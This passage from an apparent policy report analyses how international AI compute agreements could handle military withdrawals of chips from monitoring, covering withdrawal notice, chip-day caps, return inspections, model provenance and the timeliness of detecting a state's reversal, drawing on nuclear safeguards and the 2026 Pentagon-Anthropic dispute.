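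The four-month period is short enough for a member to respond to an outsider, while the 12-month period gives the remaining members time to prepare for losing one. Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

Past treaties vary widely in how much notice a state must give before withdrawing. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months, the START I treaty required six, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. Four months is shorter than the notice in most of the 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites. The treaty banning nuclear weapons also has an unusual rule that a state at war can't leave until the war ends. A similar rule for compute would keep chips under monitoring when the military most wanted them. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

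### When the government wants the chips

A government may force a developer to take capacity out of oversight against its wishes. In the United States, the main legal instrument for this is the Defense Production Act of 1950. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two of the Act's powers. The first puts government orders ahead of a company's other orders, and agencies regularly use it, including for software and IT services. The second lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as national defence requires, or force a company to accept a contract. The government used this second power during the Korean War to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian production. It has rarely used it since, although the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

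In February 2026 the government threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow unrestricted military use of its technology, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). Anthropic would not allow the technology to be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either, but wanted the restrictions removed. A legal expert told AP that nobody had ever used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service.

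After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out (Republic World, *Why Trump-Anthropic Row Puts US' Defense Production Act In Spotlight?*, 2026). The government then designated the company a supply-chain risk under a procurement law (Mondaq, *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*). This label usually goes to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026). In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

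The company kept its restrictions and lost its military business, so the courts never had to decide whether the Act could have forced it to comply. The case also concerned the terms for using a model, and the government would probably find it easier to demand chips. Rozenshtein argues that an order under the Act becomes harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to an existing product. A cloud company already rents out computing capacity, so an order for 20,000 chips would mostly change which customers it served first. The cloud company might still object that it had never hosted classified work, because the regulations normally let companies reject orders for services they don't supply.

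Refusing a valid order can bring criminal penalties. Rozenshtein expects that a company in this position would comply under protest and ask a court to intervene. If a treaty required months of notice before chips left monitoring, the company would face conflicting obligations. The treaty's parties would therefore need domestic laws that give the notice period priority over military orders, or at least require the government to declare the withdrawal when it issues the order. In the United States, the Act itself may also lapse, since Congress had last extended it only through September 2026.

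Inspectors should not count on companies to resist, either. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms by the time of the ultimatum, so one company's refusal would not have left the military without AI.

### A commercial compute reserve

Governments could also arrange access to chips in advance. In the article *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026), US Space Force major Katherine Carroll proposes treating commercial data centres as an emergency reserve. Her model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which lets the US military call on commercial airlines' aircraft. The military now keeps its classified computing in separate government-controlled data centres. Carroll argues that stocking these with extra chips for a crisis would leave expensive equipment idle most of the time and might still not provide enough computing power.

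Under Carroll's proposal, the military would run classified work on commercial chips under predefined conditions. Software would separate this work from other customers' and ensure that nothing sensitive remained afterwards. Carroll concedes that software controls are not foolproof, but thinks the risk may be worth taking if the military can retrain an important model in days instead of weeks. The rules would have to change first, since classified work must currently run in dedicated government-controlled environments.

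Such a reserve would make withdrawals faster and harder to detect. The chips would stay in their racks, and a contract signed years earlier would already allow the change of use. Software that removes every trace of the military's work would also remove evidence that inspectors might want when the chips returned to civilian use.

But a reserve could also help an agreement if its members declared it. The government would have to name the data centres in its contracts and define in advance what counts as an emergency. It could tell the other parties how many chips the reserve held and the conditions for calling on them, while keeping its military plans secret. The chips would remain in the monitored pool until the government activated the reserve. If a government declared a reserve of 20,000 chips and activated 50,000, the excess would be an obvious breach.

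### Terms for a withdrawal clause

An agreement that allows withdrawals has to set how much notice the operator must give. Notice for a limited withdrawal can be much shorter than for leaving the treaty, because most of the country's chips stay under monitoring. The notice period must at least give inspectors time to reach the site and count the chips, perhaps a few weeks. A military that needs to retrain a model in days will want an exception for emergencies. The American agreement with the IAEA shows the danger of leaving "exceptional circumstances" undefined. A safer exception would apply only to a declared reserve and require the government to notify the other parties the day it takes the chips.

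The quantity cap has to limit both the number of chips and the time they spend outside monitoring. This table shows how many FLOP withdrawn chips could perform at 40% utilisation.

| Chips withdrawn (H100-equivalents) | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 5,000 | 5.2 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 20,000 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

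Even the smallest withdrawal in the table reaches the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 in a month. A clause of this kind therefore fits an agreement with a higher ceiling. If the ceiling were 10^26, for example, 5,000 chips could stay out for a year without reaching it. The cap should cover all of a state's withdrawals together. Otherwise a government could make four withdrawals of 5,000 chips at once and use all 20,000 in one training run.

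Every withdrawal also needs an end date, because without one a temporary withdrawal could become a permanent transfer that nobody had agreed to. INFCIRC/153 requires the period to be stated only "to the extent possible", which makes sense for a submarine that may serve for decades. But if the ministry needs extra chips for an eight-month military project, it can name a date. If it wants longer, it should have to give notice again, and the extra months should count towards the cap.

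Following paragraph 14, the state can write its purpose statement in terms of what it will not do, which reveals little about the military work. For example, the ministry could declare that it will not use the chips to pre-train a model above the agreed ceiling. Inspectors could not confirm this while the chips were exempt, unless both sides had processors they trusted. The statement would still be useful if a defector or a leaked document later contradicted it, because the state could not then argue that the agreement had permitted the work.

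Before the chips leave oversight, inspectors should record their serial numbers, their types and how they connect to one another. If the chips will stay in the same building, inspectors should also check that the network taps between the exempt hall and the monitored one still work. When the chips return, inspectors would need to compare them with this record.

The exit inspection should cover models as well as chips. A company could train a model under monitoring to just below the ceiling, copy the latest saved version to the exempt pool and continue there. Each pool would stay within its own limit, but the whole run would exceed the ceiling. To prevent this, the operator could give inspectors a hash of every model it takes out, along with the number of operations already used to train it. Those operations would count towards the ceiling for any further training in the exempt pool.

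## Returning capacity and accounting for its absence

If inspectors record a batch of chips as it leaves monitoring, they can later check that every chip has come back. But a defence ministry that returns the chips still keeps the models it trained on them, the data those models generated and any better training methods it found.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so the ministry could return thousands of chips and keep running the model on a small number of others. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model capable of catastrophic harm exists, an agreement has to control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive monitoring. They also consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one is not being used for dangerous work. A single unmonitored training run could therefore make the inspectors' job permanently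 harder.

A new method can matter as much as a new model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2. If military researchers made a similar discovery on exempt chips, a civilian developer could use it to train a much stronger model without exceeding any limit on FLOP. The draft treaty would partly address this by having inspectors read the code of every training run above 10^22 FLOP and reject any method not on an approved list.

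### What 90 days allow

Suppose that a cloud company moves 10,000 H100-equivalents to the exempt pool for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. By the usual formula, at 40% utilisation, they can perform:

10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about ten times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues considered near the state of the art in August 2025.

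Whether a training run breaks an agreement depends on the agreement's compute limit, and the limits in published proposals differ by up to a factor of a thousand. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a plan for a worldwide system that could pause AI development, sets it at 10^25. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, proposals by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre set it at 10^27.

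| Limit on a training run (FLOP) | Time for 10,000 chips to reach it | Computation possible in 90 days | Chip-days needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3 days | 31 times the limit | 29,000 |
| 10^25 | 29 days | 3 times the limit | 290,000 |
| 10^27 | 8 years | 3% of the limit | 29 million |

The ministry could finish a prohibited run within the first week under the lowest limit, but after 90 days it would still be far short of the highest limit. But Miotti and Aguirre would also require a licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP, and the ministry could pass that level in a month without a licence.

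Much shorter absences matter if the ministry starts from an existing model. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. The 10,000 chips would reach it in seven hours.

### Capping chip-days

Inspectors can count the chips withdrawn to the exempt pool and the days until they return, though they can't measure the FLOP performed there. Multiplying the two counts gives chip-days, 900,000 in the example. One H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day at 40% utilisation, so a cap on chip-days also limits total computation. At that rate, a cap of about 290,000 chip-days would keep the withdrawn chips below 10^25 FLOP. The ministry could then withdraw 10,000 chips for 29 days or 3,200 chips for 90 days.

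This figure is too generous if the military uses its chips more efficiently than the inspectors assume. In one calculation, Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Each chip-day then yields 2.5 times as many operations, and the chips could perform 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP during the 90-day absence. A cautious cap for a limit of 10^25 would therefore be about 117,000 chip-days.

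The cap also has to apply to the total across withdrawals, because the ministry can save a half-trained model when it returns the chips and continue training it next time. If an agreement kept each withdrawal below 10^24 FLOP but set no overall total, the ministry could take 10,000 chips for two and a half days every month and perform 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP each time. After a year, it would have put about 10^25 FLOP into a single model, ten times the limit for one withdrawal.

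An annual cap slows this down but does not stop it. With 29,000 chip-days a year, the ministry could still put 3 × 10^24 FLOP into one model over three years. A cap that never reset would prevent this, but a state that had used up its allowance would have a reason to leave the agreement. A cap on total use over several years may be the best compromise, since a half-trained model loses value as newer methods overtake it.

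The cap also has to count chips that are always exempt. If the ministry already had 20,000 chips of its own and added the 10,000 for 90 days, it could perform 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP in one training run. A cap on withdrawals alone would cover only a third of that computation.

The chips themselves could enforce a cap. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a licence that gives each chip an allowance of clock cycles instead of an expiry date. The licence is a small signed file that specifies the chip and its allowance, and includes an identifier that prevents reuse. The chip counts its cycles and halts when it has used them up. Its clock ticks whether it is calculating or waiting for data, so the allowance works much like a cap on chip-days. The ministry could switch the chips off without using up any of its allowance.

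The design is meant to be ready within a year, ideally as an update to the firmware (built-in software) of chips already sold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a similar budget counted in FLOP, but warns that well-resourced actors may be able to tamper with firmware and that more robust hardware will take longer to develop. A defence ministry with the chips in its own building is about as well resourced as an attacker can be, so inspectors should still count chip-days themselves and treat a firmware limit as a supplement.

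### Checking the chips when they return

The published proposals do not appear to include a procedure for taking chips back from military use. Inspectors could assemble one from methods designed for other situations, such as checking new chips or monitoring chips that never leave civilian use.

Matching serial numbers comes first and requires the least adaptation. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires 14 days' notice before any transfer of chips and lets inspectors watch the transfer. It also counts broken chips as working until inspectors have certified their destruction, so the ministry would have to hand over its failed chips too. At the failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 11 of the 10,000 chips would fail in 90 days.

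Inspectors then have to find out whether anyone has altered the chips. For new devices, Aarne and Petrie suggest thorough tests on a random sample of about one in a thousand, including detailed images to compare with the approved design. The same tests could be used on returning chips, though this is an inference from their proposal, and the sample would have to be larger. Testing one in a thousand would cover only 10 of the 10,000 chips. If 100 had been altered, the sample would have a 10% chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 300 would raise the chance to 95%.

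Sealed chips would make this check faster. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second processor, which has access to all the data going in and out. Tampering with the enclosure erases the secret key that the chip uses to sign messages. A returning chip that can still sign has probably stayed sealed, and inspectors could test all 10,000 chips this way rather than a sample. This use of the key is also an inference.

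Next, inspectors must read how long each chip has run before anyone clears its memory. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes secure memory that keeps its contents without power and that only one trusted component can change. Such memory could hold a count of the chip's operating time, or even a record of the kinds of computation it performed. The proposal does not mention returning chips, but inspectors could compare the count with what the ministry declared. Nvidia's H100 cannot keep a sealed log, so inspectors would have to assume that every chip like it ran for the whole absence.

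The ministry wants the chips' memory cleared so that no secrets remain, and inspectors want it cleared so that no hidden software does. A chip's working memory empties when the power goes off, so the main concern is the permanent memory that holds its firmware. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) distinguishes attestation, in which the verifier reads some or all of a device's memory, from erasure, in which the verifier needs only proof that new data have overwritten the old. A ministry would find erasure easier to accept. Erasure methods commonly assume that the device has no outside help during the test, so inspectors would first have to disconnect the chips from the network. The paper deals with computing devices in general, so engineers would still have to adapt these methods to AI chips.

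The last two steps follow Kimpson's advice for current probes, although the chip in that experiment had not been away. Inspectors would supervise a recording of the chip's declared work, then test the monitor with known training. In the experiment, the current during text generation stayed stable over five days, and only 5 of 850 five-second samples looked unusual. Nobody has tested whether it would stay stable for 90 days, so inspectors should make a new recording when the chips return.

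The recordings need not be long, because Kimpson's reference used only about an hour and a half of recordings, spread over several days. But the experiment does not show whether inspectors would have to record all 10,000 chips or only a sample.

The final test would reveal a monitor that fails to flag training because its reference is flawed. When Kimpson ran ordinary training as a check, one such monitor flagged only 0.17% of it, while a working monitor flagged all of it. An agreement could keep counting chip-days against the ministry until the monitors pass this test, so that the ministry gains nothing by delaying the inspection.

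### Models that arrive without a training record

The ministry might train a model during the absence and then offer it to a civilian company. Inspectors can check the records of models trained in the monitored pool by repeating parts of the training, but for this model they would have only the weights and whatever the ministry tells them.

The ministry could keep its own training record. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents ways for a developer to show a verifier which data produced a model. In one, the developer commits in advance to the random numbers used in training. In another, the verifier can test whether particular data were part of the training, because a model briefly does unusually well on data it has just seen. These checks caught a wide variety of false records in experiments. But the ministry would have to decide before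 training began that the model might later enter civilian use, and someone would have to check the record against data that may be classified.

If there is no record, inspectors could still learn something from the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviews methods for tracing models whose weights are public, including some that reconstruct a family tree of models from the weights alone. Inspectors might use them to show that a military model descends from a civilian one that left monitoring earlier, but the methods would not show how much training the ministry had added. Testing the model's abilities would not establish this either, since Petrie and colleagues regard it as a very difficult open problem to make such tests reliable when the developer wants to mislead the tester.

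The simplest rule would be for inspectors to attribute to the model all the computation that the exempt chips could have performed, plus any training before the withdrawal. If only the withdrawn chips were available, they could have performed 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The model could therefore not run in the monitored pool under a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP. It could run under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but the 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP would count towards the limit in any further training.

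A more lenient rule would treat the model like those that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using these older models but limit further training to 10^23 FLOP. They accept this because the weights of many older models are already public and nobody can recall them. Treating new military models the same way would reward a ministry for training them in secret.

Cloud providers could help keep out unapproved models. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would manage training data, verify a model's training, and send a hash of the final weights to the cloud provider. The provider would refuse to run any model whose hash does not match. This works only if the provider is independent of the developer. If the provider's own government trained the model, inspectors would have to rely on network taps and repeated computations instead.

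Even if the military model's weights are excluded, a company could transfer its capabilities to an approved civilian model by training that model on text the military one generated, a technique called distillation. The draft treaty offers some protection because developers would have to show inspectors all the data for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. But text carries no reliable mark of its origin, so inspectors could easily mistake the military model's output for ordinary data.

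### Keeping civilian models out of the exempt pool

Models can also move from civilian to military use. A ministry that copies the best civilian model does not need to train its own, so a cap on chip-days would limit only how far it could improve the copy.

Petrie and colleagues propose controlled deployment, in which a model's weights work only on approved devices. The second processor in each sealed enclosure would encrypt the weights before they left the chip, and only the processors in other approved devices would have the keys to decrypt them, so a copy on any other hardware would be useless. Petrie and colleagues suggest a state could use this to assure others that its civilian models run only in known civilian data centres and not secretly in military systems. Baker and colleagues think such chips, or network taps, might make it possible to verify that a powerful model stays contained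 and that all its uses are known.

When chips left the monitored pool, the parties could remove them from the list of approved devices, and civilian models would no longer run on them. The same mechanism might also tie models trained on exempt chips to exempt hardware, so that a military model could not run in a civilian data centre unless both sides agreed to release it. Petrie and colleagues propose neither use, but both follow from how the encryption works.

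Controlled deployment has to start before a model leaves the approved devices, so it cannot restrict models whose weights are already public or stored as ordinary files. An operator would have to compromise many chips to evade a limit on training, but Aarne and Petrie note that extracting a powerful model may take only one compromised device. Random sampling is poorly suited to finding a single altered chip, since even a sample of 300 would miss it 97% of the time.

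A defence ministry may also refuse to give up its own country's best models. The parties could let it use them on a short list of approved military devices, with safeguards it could not remove.

### What the military would have to reveal

To the military, returning chips to monitoring looks like an inspection of secret work after the fact. Operating records could reveal when a programme was busiest, and a training record could expose intelligence data. Harack and colleagues call this conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. States believe the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure.

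Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar objection by accepting limits on what they could see. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors had to count the warheads on a missile without learning their design. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes how the host opened the front of the missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count the shapes beneath it.

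The equivalent for chips would be a statement that reveals only whether the military kept to the limit. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the processors in the sealed enclosures would combine their records and sign a joint claim, for example that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train. They could also certify that no model above a certain size had ever been trained on a given set of chips. For the 10,000 returning chips, inspectors would learn that no training run had exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but not whether the ministry had trained anything, or what. Inspectors should ask only about the agreed limit, because answers about several amounts would reveal the size of the run.

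Such a claim covers only the chips that sign it. If the ministry spread a training run over the 10,000 chips and others without sealed processors, the signed total would be too low, so inspectors would still have to count the chip-days of the chips without them.

The ministry may also distrust a device that can see all its data, especially if a rival helped to design it. Petrie and colleagues would let anyone examine the design, and the parties could choose a verification-only version. Scher and colleagues would use more automated checks at sensitive sites and give foreign inspectors less access there, but they acknowledge that other parties may see the different treatment as unfair.

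A ministry that rejected the sealed processors could still return its chips, because inspectors can count chip-days without any information from inside the exempt pool. But they would count all 900,000 chip-days as used, even if the chips had been idle most of the time, and would attribute 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP to any model the ministry wanted to release.

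## Detecting a reversal in time to respond

Inspectors can stop a defence ministry from training a forbidden model on civilian chips if they arrive while the training is under way. Once it has finished, they can still recover the chips, but the ministry will already have copied the model. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that discovery at that stage gives the other side information but no warning. The checks in an agreement therefore have to be fast as well as accurate, and governments have to be ready to act on the results.

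### Six layers of checks

A state could break an agreement by making a false declaration, by honestly declaring work that the rules forbid, by doing undeclared work on declared chips, or by using chips it never declared. Baker and colleagues design their system to rule out all four. They judge the whole system by its weakest part, since that is where a state would cheat. If inspectors would detect 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, the chance of catching a state that cheats is about 20%, and better power meters would not raise it. Small violations of different kinds can also add up, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting each check's threshold at half the amount that matters overall.

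They describe six layers of verification. Each layer, if fully developed, could address all four kinds of violation without help from the others.

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips keep signed records of their own work | Current chips are probably too easy to hack |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy data that pass between chips | The fullest version needs redesigned networking hardware |
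| Physical sensors and re-execution | Inspectors compare power use with the declared work and repeat part of it | Measurements leave sizeable margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through protected channels | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Governments collect evidence without the operator's help | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

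The technical layers need the most work. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the technologies that Intel and AMD use to protect computations. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s because of flawed security would cost $120 billion.

The layers that rely on people could start much sooner. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret project of that size would include many potential informants. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests paying informants, as the US financial regulator does, and offering them and their families asylum. But it also predicts that AI systems will take over much of AI research, which would leave fewer people to inform.

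A military would probably not allow taps or sensors in the exempt pool. Unless the military accepted sealed processors, the other side would depend almost entirely on informants and its own intelligence agencies to monitor that pool. In practice, the design might have six layers for civilian chips and two for military ones.

### Four kinds of reversal

If an operator openly switches off the monitors, the verifier will notice almost immediately. In the design in *A system overview*, for example, the hashes from the network taps would stop arriving. The verifier can't tell from this whether the outage was deliberate or caused by a power cut, or what the chips are doing during it. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself, so the verifier would not have to prove what the chips had done. The parties would still have to agree how long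 an innocent outage may last. Even a day would be too long for 100,000 H100s, which could exceed the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in that time.

If the operator leaves the monitors on and uses the chips for undeclared training, the first sign would probably be an unusual pattern of power use. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a building's power meter, and most disguised training runs set off an alarm within a day. Confirming the alarm takes longer, because inspectors have to compare the declared work with sampled records and repeat some of it. Baker and colleagues imagine such checks every few months or every few days, with costs rising roughly in proportion to frequency. Until the inspectors finish, they do not know how large any training run is, or whether a machine simply malfunctioned.

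Chips may also disappear. Aarne and Petrie describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government reports that it has lost some chips and nobody can tell whether it really has. If operators must report losses promptly, the verifier will learn of them within days. Otherwise it will find out at the next inspection, or sooner if security cameras like those Scher and Thiergart propose recorded the chips leaving. Neither a report nor a recording shows where the chips are now.

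Locks on the chips would make their location less important. If chips went missing, the parties could refuse to renew the chips' licences. The chips would keep working until their licences expired, then stop wherever they were. A government that had honestly lost its chips would give up nothing by agreeing to this, and Aarne and Petrie see it as a way to rebuild confidence after a genuine loss.

Most chips now in use have no such locks. For these, an agreement could count missing chips as part of the state's exempt pool until inspectors found them. A state that lost 2,000 chips would then have 2,000 fewer to exempt, which would give it a reason to look after its chips.

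If a ministry fails to return withdrawn chips by the agreed date, the verifier can notice without any instrument, but this warning comes late. If 10,000 chips are due back after 90 days, they could already have performed 31% of 10^26 FLOP by then, and would need another 203 days to perform the rest. With the same due date, 100,000 chips could have passed 10^26 FLOP two months earlier. The due date is therefore a useful warning only if a cap on chip-days keeps the whole withdrawal well below the ceiling. The verifier also can't tell whether the military project has merely overrun, unless the ministry gave notice of an extension beforehand.

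### Warning time and response time

These warnings come soon enough if they pass a simple test:

detection time + response time < time until the reversal pays off

As a first approximation, a reversal becomes worthwhile once the chips reach the agreement's ceiling on a training run. The table shows how long that takes at 40% utilisation, and how much time is left to respond if detection takes a day, a week or 30 days.

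| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Ceiling (FLOP) | Time to reach it | Left after 1 day | Left after 1 week | Left after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^24 | 3 days | 2 days | None | None |
| 10,000 | 10^25 | 29 days | 28 days | 22 days | None |
| 10,000 | 10^26 | 293 days | 292 days | 286 days | 263 days |
| 100,000 | 10^24 | 7 hours | None | None | None |
| 100,000 | 10^25 | 3 days | 2 days | None | None |
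| 100,000 | 10^26 | 29 days | 28 days | 22 days | None |

During the response, the verifier asks for an explanation and inspectors visit the site. Governments then have to agree on what the evidence means and impose a penalty severe enough to stop the work. If all this took a month, which would be quick for international sanctions, the only one of the six combinations in the table that would leave enough time is 10,000 chips under a ceiling of 10^26. If governments could act within two weeks, they could also stop 100,000 chips from reaching 10^26, as long as they learned of the reversal within a week or so. Under a ceiling of 10^24, diplomacy would be too slow in every case, and only chips that block forbidden work could enforce the limit.

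Governments can respond faster if they match the reversal instead of trying to stop it. In a verification-only design, a government can lift the limits on its own chips as soon as it decides to. If detection took one day and the decision took six, a rival with the same number of chips would be only a week behind. Matching reduces what a state can gain by cheating, but it starts the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

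The table also assumes that the ministry starts training from scratch. If it already had a model trained with nine-tenths of the compute the ceiling allows, it would need only a tenth of the time. At a ceiling of 10^26, that is 29 days with 10,000 chips and three days with 100,000.

### How nuclear inspectors define timely detection

Nuclear inspectors have worked with a similar test for decades. Under the IAEA's INFCIRC/153, safeguards aim to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in time, and to deter it through the risk of early detection. These terms were not quantified at first. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), an advisory group proposed numbers in 1977 for how much material matters, how soon inspectors should detect its loss, how likely they should be to detect it, and how often they may raise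 a false alarm.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for waste. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn the material into a weapon's metal parts if it had prepared everything else. The quantities and conversion times below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary. The timeliness goals, which guide how often inspectors check, come from an earlier edition quoted by Cochran.

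| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in most other forms | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

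The IAEA also distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which it removes that quantity in small amounts over time. Under a compute agreement, a state might remove 10,000 chips in a day or 300 a month for three years. Frequent checks that catch the abrupt removal may miss the gradual one.

Cochran considers the agency's goals inadequate. A state could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts in 7 to 10 days, but the goal allows inspectors a month to notice that the metal is missing. Both figures are the agency's own, so the comparison is hard to dismiss. Cochran also thinks even a month would be too short for diplomatic pressure to work. Inspections were less frequent than the goals required because of money shortages and resistance from member states. The comparison with conversion times suggests that a compute agreement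 should first establish how long governments need to respond, then require checks frequent enough to give them that time.

A compute version of the significant quantity could be measured in chip-days, like the cap on withdrawals. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days. Because inspectors want to intervene long before a run finishes, they might set the significant quantity at a tenth of that, or 290,000 chip-days. A reversal with 10,000 chips would reach this threshold in 29 days, and one with 100,000 chips would reach it in about three.

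Conversion time would depend on the condition of the chips, just as it depends on the form of nuclear material. A hall of linked chips with a partly trained model in storage resembles plutonium metal, because the chips could resume training within hours. Chips scattered in small groups are more like low-enriched uranium, because someone would first have to move and connect them. Article II of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could help to distinguish the two cases. It treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together, or have links between machines that carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total.

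Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in bulk, because inspectors can count them exactly. Cochran estimates that the normal measurement error at a large plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel is five to ten significant quantities a year. However, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), which examines 24 of the agency's tools, gives a low feasibility rating to hardware inventories modelled on the agency's lists of nuclear material, because no international body has the power to demand them.

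The IAEA's quantity for highly enriched uranium was 25 kilograms in 2005 and is the same today. The compute quantity, like a cap on the exempt pool, would have to shrink as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 290,000 chip-days would fall to about 32,000 after two years.

Technical experts can't settle such numbers alone. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. Each figure reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, not a finding from seismology. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

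### False alarms and plausible accidents

Detection deters a state only if the state expects to suffer for it. *A system overview* gives the condition, which comes from research on computer security:

chance of detection × cost of detection > gain from cheating

Suppose a secret training run is worth $10 billion to a government and the chance of detection is 80%. The penalty must then exceed $12.5 billion to deter the run. If the government could pass off half of all detections as accidents, the chance of being penalized would fall to 40%, and the penalty would have to exceed $25 billion.

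A violator can plausibly blame an accident because accidents do happen. *A system overview* points out that a hash may fail to match because somebody cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software misjudged an unusual case. A verifier who treated every fault as a deliberate violation would soon destroy the agreement. The draft cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

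Even a good instrument produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. In the simulation of a building's power meter, the program raised a false alarm on 0.1% of days. A verifier who used it in 100 halls would receive about 37 false alarms a year, and the first alarm from a real violation would look like all the others. Waiting for a second alarm from the same hall on the following day would reduce false alarms to about one every 27 years, but would add a day's delay. This assumes that false alarms occur at random, whereas a hall doing unusual but lawful work might set off the meter every day.

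*A system overview* recommends testing the whole system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. The parties should also agree on a procedure for investigating alarms that always ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. Baker and colleagues set out steps that such a procedure could include, from the cheapest to the most drastic:

1. The verifier asks for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, as some arms control treaties provide.
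2. Inspectors take more samples and conduct more interviews at the suspect site.
3. The operator accepts more intrusive checks. For example, tests may report more than a pass or fail, or people may read records that only programs had read before.
4. The operator switches off some or all of its chips while the investigation continues.
5. The other parties impose part of a penalty, so that a state can't get away with a long series of ambiguous incidents.

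Switching off the chips is the most useful of these steps when time is short, because the training run can't advance while investigators work out what happened, though this only works on chips that inspectors can find. A pause would be fairly cheap. At $2 an hour for an H100, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use elsewhere, pausing 100,000 chips for a week would cost about $34 million. The parties could compensate operators for pauses that turned out to be unnecessary, which would make operators less likely to resist.

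An investigation may establish that somebody cheated without showing whether a company acted alone or its government was involved. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations, which they should notice before an international verifier does. A government that promptly reported a company would have some claim to innocence, while one that stayed silent would look complicit. This would work less well for military projects, because the government may be the customer.

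### Continuous monitoring and inspections

Past arms control treaties offer some evidence about how to organise the checks. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala University) analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international institution 47% of the time. Institutions were also eight to nine times as likely as national inspectors to use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals.

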